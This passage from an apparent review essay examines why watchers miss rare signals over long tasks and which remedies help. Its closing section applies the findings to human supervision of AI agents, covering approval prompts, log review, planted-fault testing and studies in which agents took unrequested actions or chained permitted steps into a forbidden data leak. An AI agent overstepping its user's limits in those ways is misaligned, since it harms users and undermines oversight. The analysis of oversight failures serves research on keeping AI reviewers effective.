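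The result for stray thoughts is also open to doubt, because people rated them only once, at the end. A single rating can't show whether their minds wandered more in the last few minutes than in the first. A correlation with a decline is also harder to find than one with an average, because the difference between two noisy scores is usually less reliable than their average. If each period's score has a reliability of 0.8 and the first and last periods correlate at 0.6, the average has a reliability of 0.88 but the difference only 0.5. Low reliability can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same people's ratings of alertness did correlate with the decline.

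### Losing control of attention

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek tried to reconcile the two theories in 2015, in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. They proposed that the total capacity for attention stays constant during a watch, and that a control process divides it between the task and the person's own thoughts. Attention tends to drift towards those thoughts by default, so keeping it on the task takes continuous control. As that control weakens with time, more of the capacity goes to mind-wandering.

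This account explains why people's minds can wander more during easy tasks without hurting performance much. Suppose a person has 100 units of capacity. An easy task needs 30, which leaves 70 for daydreaming, and a hard task needs 80, which leaves 20. If daydreaming takes 15 units at the start of a watch and 40 at the end, the easy task still gets everything it needs, but the hard one ends up 20 short. Performance therefore falls faster in the hard task, as resource theory also predicts, so experiments that vary only task difficulty can't show which account is right.

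Gartenberg and colleagues describe the weakening of control as depletion, with executive control as the resource that runs down. If that is right, their account still relies on exhaustion, but of the ability to direct attention rather than the capacity for it. It is then quite close to the account of Helton and Russell, who also say that executive resources run low. It is also open to the same charge of circularity unless someone can measure control independently.

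Gartenberg and colleagues favour a related idea. One of them, Gunzelmann, had built a computer model of it with Veksler in 2018. In the model, goal-directed thinking breaks down for tens of milliseconds at a time, and these "microlapses" become more common as the watch goes on. A single microlapse delays the response only a little, but each one makes another more likely before the event is over. The delays therefore add up, and sometimes the person responds too late or not at all.

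The model predicts that people slow down most in the later stages of dealing with an event. In the eye-tracking experiment with pairs of letters, the students' delays were particularly marked in those stages, which supports the prediction. The similar slowing in the successive and simultaneous tasks also fits a single control process better than a separate memory resource. But plain tiredness might also explain the slowing, since the experiment didn't test what caused the microlapses.

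### Is the task worth the effort?

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that performance declines because people's priorities change, not because anything runs out. Attention given to a dull task isn't available for anything else, such as planning dinner or worrying about an exam. The longer the watch continues without much happening, the less valuable it seems compared with these alternatives, and attention shifts towards them. On this opportunity-cost account, people feel effort because they are giving up something better.

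If attention drifts away rather than running out, raising the value of the task should restore performance immediately, even after an hour. In Norman Mackworth's experiment, a telephone message telling watchers to try harder had that effect in the middle of a watch. A strict version of resource theory has trouble explaining this, because encouragement shouldn't restore a resource that has run out. A resource theorist could reply that tired people keep some capacity in reserve, or can make a brief extra effort and perform worse later. The message may also have made watchers readier to report doubtful jumps, so the recovery in detection doesn't prove that they were attending better.

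Another test is to give people two tasks at once. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people across two experiments do a driving task while responding to targets for about 12 minutes. They reasoned that performance should decline when events come quickly if the cause is overload, and when events come slowly if the cause is boredom. If people instead move their attention to wherever it is most useful, one task might improve while the other gets worse, or the response criterion might shift.

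Rann and Almor found that the decline depended on which measure they used and how quickly the targets came, and concluded that overload, boredom and opportunity cost all play a part. That may well be true, and they point out that the theories don't exclude one another. But because the results support all three, they do little to show how much each contributes.

### What pupils show

Pupils widen slightly when something catches a person's attention, even if the light stays the same. Researchers use this as an indirect sign of activity in the locus coeruleus, a small region in the brainstem that helps control alertness. In 1982 Jackson Beatty had people listen to tones for 48 minutes and report the slightly quieter ones. Their pupils widened less in response to the quieter tones as the task went on, but their size before each of these tones changed little.

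Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, found much the same with a visual task. Twenty-eight students watched four striped discs for 30 minutes. The discs turned together in steps, twice a second, and the students pressed the space bar whenever one fell out of step, which happened six times a minute.

| | First 10 minutes | Second 10 minutes | Last 10 minutes |
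|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 69.2% | 62.5% | 59.6% |
| Response time for hits | 651 ms | 687 ms | 704 ms |
| Criterion (c) | 0.96 | 1.11 | 1.15 |

False alarms averaged 1.1% and d′ averaged 2.93, and neither changed significantly. Martin and colleagues attribute the decline to growing caution. But with only 28 people, they could have missed a small loss of sensitivity, and the averages are compatible with a fall in d′ of around 0.1. Slower responses may also have added to the misses, because a press more than 1,156 milliseconds after a signal counted as a false alarm.

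Pupils dilated less and less around each button press over the three periods, while their size beforehand showed no consistent change. This happened during a decline that appeared in the criterion but not significantly in d′. Someone who saw only the pupil data might have taken them as a sign of fading perception.

The pupils also widened more after a missed signal than after an ordinary step. This suggests that people sometimes registered a signal without reporting it, as a cautious watcher would. Martin and colleagues warn that late button presses might explain part of the effect. The difference was clear in the first 20 minutes but not in the last ten, perhaps because missed signals were registering less strongly. That would fit growing inattention, but the change over time wasn't statistically significant.

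Martin and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the decrement comes from exhaustion, mind-wandering or a loss of control. They didn't ask participants how hard they were working or what they were thinking about, because interrupting the watch would have given them a rest.

### What each theory predicts

The theories are about why attention changes. Sensitivity, the criterion and lapses describe how responses change, and each theory is compatible with changes in more than one of them.

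| Theory | Sensitivity | Criterion | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource theory | Falls, especially in demanding tasks | May become stricter as discrimination gets worse | May increase when little capacity is left |
| Mindlessness | Stays the same while attending, though calculated d′ can fall | Appears to move towards the routine response | Increase with monotony |
| Resource-control | Falls if the task gets too little attention | No definite prediction | Increase as control weakens |
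| Opportunity cost | Falls if people choose to attend less closely | May shift to suit the perceived payoffs | Increase as the task seems less worthwhile |

A fall in d′ fits all four rows, at least if researchers calculate it without allowing for lapses. Even a real loss of sensitivity needn't come from exhaustion. Suppose a watcher gathers evidence steadily for as long as they look at an event. If the random errors from one moment to the next are independent, d′ grows with the square root of the viewing time, so looking half as long at each event would lower their d′ from 2.49 to 1.76. The fall would be the same whether they looked away because they were exhausted, were thinking about something else, or had decided that a quick glance was enough.

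Exhaustion can likewise make people more cautious. When signals are rare, a watcher who becomes worse at recognizing them has good reason to report fewer. Suppose a watcher sees one signal per hundred events, weighs misses and false alarms equally, and always uses the best criterion. If d′ falls from 2.49 to 1.76, β stays at 99, but c rises from 1.85 to 2.61. Hits fall from 27% to 4%, and false alarms from one in 1,000 non-signals to about one in 4,000. With so few false alarms, an experimenter could easily conclude that the watcher had only become more cautious, even though a loss of sensitivity caused the whole change.

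Mindlessness is just as hard to recognize from a single measure, because lapses can look like growing caution or a loss of sensitivity. Psychometric functions can reveal the lapses, but a person may lapse because they are worn out, are bored, or can no longer control their thoughts. To find out which, experimenters would have to change one possible cause at a time and measure false alarms and lapses as well as hits. For instance, they could raise the stakes late in a watch without changing how rare or visible the signals are.

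## Which remedies restore detection, and what do they change?

Klein and Feltmate report that in Norman Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. That failure is puzzling, because in other accounts the telephone message was a request to try harder. Perhaps the call helped because it interrupted the watch, regardless of what the caller said.

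These results cover only detections, so they don't show whether the remedies changed sensitivity, caution or lapses. Experimenters can use a remedy to identify the cause of the decrement only if they also measure false alarms, and preferably lapses.

### Rest breaks

Even very short rests can help. In the early experiment in which people watched a clock while responding to flashes of light, one group stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes. Their detections fell much less than those of people who watched without a break, and their responses to the light slowed much less too.

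Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, compared rest with other ways of spending a break. Students saw a small oval for a fifth of a second, 50 times a minute, and pressed a key if it was 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen instead of 20. Nearly one oval in five was a signal. After two blocks, the students had a break of about 1.8 minutes and then did a final block.

In the first experiment, with 266 students, A′ rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after a rest. It fell from 0.908 to 0.883 in students who continued without a break. It fell by almost as much in those who spent the interruption looking for the letter O among Ds, so changing tasks did not work as well as resting. The second experiment had 521 students, longer blocks, and two more groups, who did short memory tests with letters or with the positions of dots.

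| Activity during the interruption | A′ before and after | Response time before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860, 0.913 | 557 ms, 545 ms |
| Memory for letters | 0.859, 0.882 | 558 ms, 562 ms |
| Looking for the letter O | 0.867, 0.871 | 551 ms, 576 ms |
| Memory for positions | 0.863, 0.853 | 545 ms, 563 ms |
| Same task, no break | 0.874, 0.831 | 558 ms, 599 ms |

Helton and Russell predicted from resource theory that rest would help most and continuing without a break would help least. They expected the letter memory test to come second because it shared least with the main task. Five activities can be ranked in 120 ways, and only two fit the prediction, so they put the probability of a chance match at 1.7%. This figure overstates the support for resource theory, because almost any theory predicts that rest will be best and no break worst. With those two places fixed, the other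 three activities can be ranked in only six ways, two of which fit, so the chance of a match is one in three.

The improvement after rest also may not be an improvement in discrimination. In the earlier example, a watcher with a constant d′ of 2 relaxed the criterion c from 1 to 0, and A′ rose from 0.86 to 0.91, nearly as much as it rose after the rest. A two-minute break probably doesn't shift the criterion that far, since c rose by only about 0.2 over half an hour in the experiment with turning discs. But a smaller shift combined with fewer lapses could explain the result. Helton and Russell reported A′ and response times but no measure of the criterion.

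Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, tried to separate these possibilities. Forty-five students did the SART, pressing a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, they watched a three-minute film of landscapes, did a different demanding task for three minutes, or continued the SART. The experimenters asked the students at 34 points during the SART whether they were on task.

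Chen and colleagues analysed the answers with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary for either pressing or withholding. The drift rate is how fast the evidence accumulates, so it is comparable to sensitivity. For the digit 3, the drift rate fell by 0.60 in the students who kept going and by 0.43 in those who switched tasks, but by only 0.07 in those who rested. Mind-wandering increased in all three groups, and neither kind of break reduced it.

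A rest therefore seems to have helped people process the digits better without making their minds wander less. The breaks also protected accuracy just before people reported being on task, but not just before they reported being off task. This is better evidence for restored discrimination than a rise in A′, but each group had only 13 to 17 students, and results from the fast-paced SART may not hold for slow vigilance tasks.

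People may also need to know when a break will end for it to restore detection. The students who rested in Helton and Russell's study saw a countdown. Helton and Russell suggest that when people don't know how long a break will last, waiting for the task to resume can itself become a vigilance task.

### Brief switches to another task

Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras proposed in 2011 that briefly dropping the goal of a task and taking it up again should prevent the decrement, even without a rest. They argued that the mind stops registering a goal it has held for too long, just as people stop feeling the clothes on their skin.

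University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes a test of brief diversions with 84 people doing a repetitive 50-minute task. Two groups memorised four digits beforehand and were told to respond if one appeared. Digits appeared twice during the task for one of these groups and never for the other. A third group saw the digits and ignored them, and a fourth did the task alone. Performance fell in every group except the one that saw the digits and had to respond to them.

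Two interruptions in 50 minutes seem unlikely to be enough, and a larger test found no such benefit. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, gave 498 people a visual vigilance task, some with brief task switches and some with cues unrelated to the task. Sensitivity declined and responses slowed as much in these groups as in the comparison groups. Workload ratings and stray thoughts didn't differ either, and the Bayesian analysis gave substantial evidence against any effect.

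If Ariga and Lleras's groups were equal in size, each had 21 people. An experiment with groups that small needs a true difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so this one could have missed a moderate decline in the switch group. The larger study is the better guide to brief switches in general, though a switch that fails in one task might still help in another.

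Longer switches have had mixed results. In the first experiment of *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, people slowed down less after either a rest or a different demanding task, but detection was equally accurate in all groups, including the one that worked without a break. Whether the breaks appeared to work therefore depended on whether speed or hits were measured.

### Cues and reminders

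A cue that announces a likely signal can keep detection steady, as in the air traffic experiment where a voice said "LOOK". Expectations alone could explain why more reliable cues worked better. Signals made up 20%, 16% or 8% of the five updates after a cue that was right 100%, 80% or 40% of the time. With sensitivity constant at a d′ of 2, a watcher who weighed all errors equally and used the best criterion would detect 62%, 57% or 41% of those signals.

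With a perfect cue, lapses between cues also do no harm. But it requires a person or system that can already identify when signals are coming, which is most of the watcher's work.

Gawron lists a more practical remedy, which is to show watchers a sample signal from time to time so that they remember what to look for. This should help most in successive tasks if memory of the standard fades. Reece describes a similar experiment that Baker and O'Hanlon ran in 1968, in which people watched for changes in brightness for 90 minutes. One group could press a button to light up a duplicate display next to the main one, and two other groups saw the duplicate once every half hour.

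Average detection was no better in any of these groups than in a group that never saw the duplicate. People who used the button, and those in one of the other two groups, were more likely to detect the first signal after the duplicate than signals at other times. But in both of those groups, two real signals always came within the 14 events after the duplicate, so it probably worked as a cue, and there is little reason to think that it refreshed anyone's memory.

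### Training at realistic signal rates

If watchers become cautious because training led them to expect too many signals, trainers can make signals as rare in training as they are on the job. Gawron reports that this reduced the decrement in newly trained operators, which was otherwise much larger than in experienced operators. She attributes the problem to a conservative rule that trainees learn when signals are frequent. Signal detection theory predicts the reverse, because frequent signals justify a lax criterion, which becomes stricter when the trainee starts the real watch.

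However, a remedy can reduce the decrement without helping the watcher detect more signals. In the earlier example, the watcher trained with 18% signals and then watched for 2%, and adapting to the true rate cut hits from 60% to 17%. Training with 2% signals would remove this decline because the watcher would start at 17%.

Realistic training still helps by reducing false alarms early in the watch, from about 4% of non-signals to 0.2% in this example. An employer who worries more about missed signals would do better to tell trainees how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

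### Paying for hits

A bonus for each detected signal also makes misses matter more, but its effect depends on why hits have fallen. The table shows hit and false-alarm rates after different remedies for the earlier example of a watcher whose hits dropped from 80% to 65%, under each of three possible reasons for the drop. The bonus triples the stake on signals relative to non-signals, and the watcher responds by cutting β to a third. The stronger signal adds 0.46 to d′.

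| Remedy | Criterion had become stricter | Discrimination had weakened | Lapses on 19% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65%, 1.8% | 65%, 5% | 65%, 4.1% |
| Bonus for hits | 80%, 4.9% | 82%, 13% | 73%, 9% |
| Stronger signal | 80%, 1.8% | 80%, 5% | 73%, 4.1% |
| End to the lapses | 65%, 1.8% | 65%, 5% | 80%, 5% |

Like an instruction to report anything doubtful, the bonus works well only for the watcher who had become more cautious. In 1,000 events with ten signals, a watcher whose discrimination has weakened finds fewer than two extra signals and raises about 84 extra false alarms. For the watcher with lapses, false alarms more than double and hits still don't recover, unless the bonus also keeps the watcher's attention on the display.

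The table also shows that a remedy's success isn't enough to establish what caused the decrement. A stronger signal restores the hit rate of both the cautious watcher and the watcher who had lost sensitivity, so an experimenter who counted only hits might wrongly conclude that both had lost sensitivity.

Real people respond to payoffs less predictably, as the experiments by Guralnick, Williges and Levine showed. Other incentives have worked better. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, describe a 2015 experiment by Hopstaken and others in which tired participants learned that their remaining time depended on how well they did. Their accuracy and the widening of their pupils in response to events both returned to their levels in the first blocks. Gawron cites a 1975 experiment in which people performed better under the threat of an electric shock.

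If accuracy can recover that quickly, some of the decline in Hopstaken's task came from unwillingness to keep trying. Pupil responses don't show whether discrimination improved, because they also shrank in the experiment with turning discs, where the main change was in the criterion. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) are more pessimistic about incentives. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, they argue that motivation has a modest effect and can't reliably overcome the limits of attention. A brief extra effort near the end of a session is compatible with their view.

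### Stimulants and stimulation

Gawron says that caffeine and nicotine reduce the decrement. Sharpe and colleagues say that caffeine and modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, reduce it substantially but don't eliminate it. Both reviews connect these results with arousal theory, in which monotony makes people less alert, so detection falls.

A smaller decrement could mean that the drugs prevent lapses, improve discrimination or merely relax the criterion. To find out which, experimenters would need a task that produces many false alarms and includes some unmistakable signals. Sharpe and colleagues also ask whether the drugs let people watch well for longer or merely postpone the same decline.

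Arousal theory also predicts that a more interesting environment will help, even if the added sights and sounds are irrelevant to the task. In a 1963 experiment that Reece describes, McGrath found that people watching a display detected more signals with varied sounds in the background than with constant noise. People listening for signals did better with something interesting to look at. But in the same year, Bakan and Manley found that listeners did better blindfolded. They suggested that ordinary sights had made people too aroused to perform at their best. If too much arousal is as bad as too little, the theory can explain either result unless someone measures arousal separately.

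### Feedback and inserted signals

Feedback about missed signals might break the vicious circle that Baker described. In the earlier example, accurate feedback would keep the watcher's estimate from falling below the true rate of 2%, but the hit rate would still settle at 17%. So if feedback restores detection fully, as it may have for Mackworth, it must do more than correct watchers' expectations. It may also teach them to discriminate better or make them feel that someone cares about the result.

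Gawron considers feedback difficult to provide in real work. Whoever gives it must know which signals the watcher missed, and usually nobody does. A supervisor can insert artificial signals and give feedback on those, knowing exactly when they occurred. Adding them also makes signals more common, which should limit how strict the criterion becomes.

Wilkinson tested both ideas in 1964. People listened for an hour a day over five days and had to tell half-second tones from slightly shorter ones. They did the ordinary task in three sessions, and in the other two Wilkinson added 40 artificial signals. For three groups, these were identical to the real signals. One of these groups had full feedback, one had partial feedback and one had none. A fourth group also had full feedback, but its artificial signals were longer tones.

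According to Reece, people detected more real signals when artificial ones were added, and more still when they had feedback. They also made more false alarms than in the ordinary sessions, so Wilkinson's results suggest a laxer criterion. But longer artificial tones, which differed from the real signals, helped even more than identical ones. This is odd if artificial signals help only by making real ones seem more common. Perhaps the longer tones also made the session less monotonous.

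Reece's second experiment supports the claim that artificial signals affect the criterion. During a visual task, she kept the share of real signals constant and gradually increased the share of artificial signals. The criterion held steady and the decrement disappeared. The same happened in a group for whom real signals became more common.

Budin found in 1965 that a small number of artificial signals helped keep performance stable, while a large number made the decrement worse. Gawron compares false signals to crying wolf and cites a 1979 experiment with a simulated radar display in which irrelevant signals greatly delayed people's responses to real ones.

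### Projected threats at airports

Airport security has adopted artificial signals on a large scale. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to 1964, when Broadbent mentioned a common suggestion that such signals might help radar operators and industrial inspectors. In the modern version, threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag.

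*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a system that shows screeners a message when they detect a projected threat or fail to respond in time, and another when they raise an alarm but the machine has projected nothing. The system therefore combines inserted signals with feedback, and an improvement in detection could come from either.

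Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a bomb, and a screener has a d′ of 3 and weighs all errors equally. Using the best criterion, the screener would catch only about 1% of bombs. If the machine projects a threat into one bag in 50 and the screener can't tell projected threats from real ones, the screener's best criterion would be lax enough to catch 58% of both, while stopping about 0.3% of harmless bags. Real screeners presumably care much more about a missed bomb than a needless search, so they would start with a laxer criterion, but projected threats should still make them more willing to report.

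This works only if the projected threats look real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that some look artificial, which could undermine the system. Bassetti, who interviewed screeners and observed them at work, reported that they recognize some projected threats because they look artificial.

If the screener in the example could recognize every projected threat as artificial, they could score 100% on the projected threats and still catch only 1% of the real bombs. If 30% were recognizable, the screener would adapt to the rate of the realistic ones and catch 53% of those and of any real bombs. They would also catch all the recognizable ones, so they would score 67% on projected threats overall, and the test would overstate their detection of real bombs by 14 percentage points.

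Many European airports must retrain screeners whose hit rate on projected threat images is too low. Like a bonus, this requirement rewards hits, so a screener who is poor at telling threats from harmless items can pass by stopping more bags. The airport would also need to count false alarms to know whether a higher hit rate meant that the screener had become better at telling them apart.

### Breaks and second watchers at work

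Outside the laboratory, there is more evidence that detection declines than that any particular remedy prevents the decline. Sharpe and Tyndall say that air traffic controllers now have mandatory breaks at intervals based on vigilance research. This shows how widely people accept the laboratory findings, but not how many missed signals the breaks prevent. In a later paper, Sharpe and colleagues say that vigilance research still hasn't produced agreed limits on continuous monitoring. They call for studies that compare changes to the job, such as structured rotation, with attempts to improve the watcher's performance.

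Laboratory results are an uncertain guide to how to schedule breaks. The students in Helton and Russell's study rested after less than four minutes of a task in which nearly 20% of the stimuli were signals. A two-minute break might do less for someone who has spent an hour watching for something that happens once a month.

Adding a second watcher seems a safer remedy because it should help whatever the cause of the decline. If each of two people independently misses 35% of signals, both will miss about 12% of them. But their misses won't be independent if they use the same poor display, work the same hours or have both learned to expect no signals. Gawron cites a 1980 analysis of midair collisions in which both the pilot and the controller had failed to keep adequate watch. Those cases show that two people can miss the same danger, but not how often, because an analysis of collisions leaves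 out the occasions when one of them noticed in time.

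## What do these findings imply for people who supervise AI systems?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. People supervise an agent by approving its actions in advance, reading logs of what it has done, or reviewing its finished work. Serious faults are usually rare, so supervising an agent resembles a vigilance task, and we might expect people to miss more faults as a session goes on.

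*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. It distinguishes real-time oversight of individual outputs from slower work, such as studying a system's errors over weeks. Vigilance research is mainly relevant to real-time oversight, and only when someone does it for long stretches.

### Which laboratory tasks does AI review resemble?

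Suppose a user tells an agent that the company's auditor may receive only summary totals. Half an hour later, the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file. If the prompt shows only the command, the user has to compare it with a remembered rule, as in a successive task. This is probably the usual situation, because *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Showing the rule next to the command would make the task more like a simultaneous one.

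Approval prompts arrive slowly by laboratory standards. Parasuraman and Davies classed 24 events a minute as fast. Some users face hundreds of prompts per session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), but even 300 in an eight-hour day is fewer than one a minute. Log entries can arrive much faster. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

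| Kind of supervision | Closest laboratory task | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Approving actions under a rule given earlier | Successive, low event rate | The reviewer can look up the rule and take longer to decide |
| Watching a log as it scrolls past | High event rate, and successive if the rule isn't on the screen | The reviewer can scroll back |
| Reviewing finished work | No close equivalent | The reviewer goes looking for evidence |

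The laboratory results suggest that discrimination is most likely to weaken when someone watches a fast log and compares each action with a remembered rule. But most of the evidence comes from experiments with lights and sounds, while agents' actions are text. See and colleagues' meta-analysis included only eight successive conditions with symbols. Discrimination if anything improved in Gyles and colleagues' experiment, where people did a fast successive task with numbers as part of an imaginary cybersecurity job. Growing caution is a safer prediction, because it appeared in most kinds of laboratory task and reviewers will also learn that dangerous actions are rare.

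In most laboratory tasks the stimulus disappears within a second or two, whereas someone reviewing an AI agent's code can reread it, test it or ask the agent about it. The reviewer's d′ therefore depends partly on how much time they choose to spend. If they start spending half as long on each case, d′ will probably fall, even though they could still do as well as before if they took as long.

A backlog can also be mistaken for inattention. If an agent takes 60 actions a minute and a supervisor can read only 20, the supervisor will miss about two-thirds of the faults unless they can tell which actions need a closer look.

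A laboratory experimenter knows which events are signals, but there may be nobody who knows whether an AI agent's action is safe. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which the danger of some commands depended on facts the players didn't have. For example, letting an agent read a certain settings file exposes passwords only if the user keeps them there. Some of the approvals counted as "missed threats" were therefore reasonable.

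### Do people approve more dangerous actions later in a session?

The most direct evidence comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, which sells the coding agent. It describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

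This may be a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start, or may have had work that produced more prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake wouldn't damage their own code, so developers might do better in real work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why an automated classifier would now make these decisions by default.

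Even if individual testers did get worse, the cause is unclear, because Anthropic doesn't report how often they blocked harmless commands early and late in a session. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If testers began with a false-alarm rate of 3%, the fall in hits from 17% to 5% could have come about in any of these ways:

| Explanation | False alarms late in the session |
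|---|---|
| Testers required more evidence before blocking | 0.5% |
| Testers approved 71% of prompts without reading them | 0.9% |
| Testers became worse at recognizing dangerous commands | 3% |

Counting the harmless commands that testers blocked could show whether a weaker ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones was the whole explanation. Distinguishing reluctance to block from inattention would take thousands of harmless commands, because testers would block almost none of them in either case.

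Anthropic also suggests that many users click without thinking, because they approve 97% of prompts. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all prompts. Users do reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

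Better evidence of carelessness comes from developers. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Habit, fatigue and time pressure could each explain this. Other users turn the prompts off, which means they have stopped watching rather than become worse at it. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

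No published study of people supervising AI appears to have measured both sensitivity and the criterion over a session. We therefore do not know whether reviewers who miss more faults late in a session have become more cautious, less attentive or worse at recognizing faults.

### Faults that people miss from the start

Reviewers also miss many faults even when their performance doesn't decline over time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each approve or reject 12 actions by an agent, six of them unsafe. Most of the unsafe actions looked harmless on their own. In one, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a report that it had earlier filled with data the user had said not to share.

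Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original rule and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts with a statement linking the earlier steps to the action. The d′ and c values below count a rejection as a report of danger and pool the decisions of the 20 people who used each interface.

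| Interface | Unsafe actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Rule and full log | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Rule and linked explanation | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with more information were better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones, and also more willing to reject actions. If only their willingness to reject had changed, with c falling to 0.19 and d′ staying at 1.26, they would have rejected 67% of unsafe actions and 21% of harmless ones. The difference between the last two interfaces is uncertain, because Hossain and colleagues couldn't rule out that the linked explanation had no effect.

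The difference between the first and third interfaces only partly matches the difference between successive and simultaneous tasks. Only the third displayed the rule, but it also showed earlier steps that people needed to recognize many of the violations. The simpler prompts omitted those steps, so their users could have missed unsafe actions even with perfect attention and memory.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who reviewed every action one by one rejected 60% of these seven and about 6% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7.

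Some of the apparent misses may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to, and they may well have thought the call was helpful. Without that action, the share of unrequested actions approved by the whole group falls from 40% to 32%.

Another 35 people first wrote rules for what the agent could always do, could never do, or had to ask about. They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but allowed 60% of the unrequested actions, mostly by approving them when asked. Fewer prompts didn't make this group more careful, though the groups also differed in other ways. The study can't show whether people became less careful during the day, because the morning, afternoon and evening involved different kinds of action.

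### High confidence and changing detection

Programming tasks are even further from a laboratory watch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed.

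A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, the opposite of a vigilance decrement. Yet their average confidence in those programs hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5.

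Between rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done. One participant said that learning of a failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. This fits expectancy theory, since they had just learned that defects were more common than they had thought. But participants' checks also seemed to improve. About 91% of the programs received extra checking in both rounds, while the share for which people produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%. We would also need to know how often people suspected the correct programs to tell whether they had become more discerning or just more suspicious.

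Simple inattention doesn't explain most of the missed defects. In 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, people did at least one check beyond the one the experiment required. In 23 cases they did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five they tested for a different problem, and in another five they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it. Telling these people to stay alert might have helped less than showing them what to test.

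An obvious failure may have made people briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The correct program may have restored their trust in the agent. But the second figure comes from just six people, and the defects varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the result as suggestive.

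### What counts as a hit?

To apply signal detection theory to AI review, researchers must decide what counts as the signal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats a flawed recommendation as the signal, so a hit means rejecting that recommendation. Its overseers are language models, so its results may not apply to people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) studies people and defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice.

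Choosing whether a flaw or correct advice counts as the signal doesn't affect d′, but it reverses the sign of c. Someone who accepts 90% of correct advice and 40% of incorrect advice has a d′ of 1.53 either way. If the signal is a flaw, c is 0.51, so the person is reluctant to report flaws. If the signal is correct advice, c is −0.51, so the person is quick to accept advice as correct. Both values describe the same behaviour, so anyone comparing criteria across studies has to check which definition each study uses.

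### Testing reviewers with planted faults

An organization could investigate a decline by planting known faults among ordinary cases, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 university experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experimenters planted 26 errors and compared the experts' responses to these with their responses to 80 correct ratings. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

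Consider a reviewer whose hits on planted faults fall from 80% to 65% during a shift, like the watcher in the earlier example, and who at first wrongly flags 5% of benign cases, meaning cases without a fault. If the reviewer sees n benign cases in each period and the false-alarm rate goes from F₁ to F₂, the standard error of the change is:

√{[F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / n}

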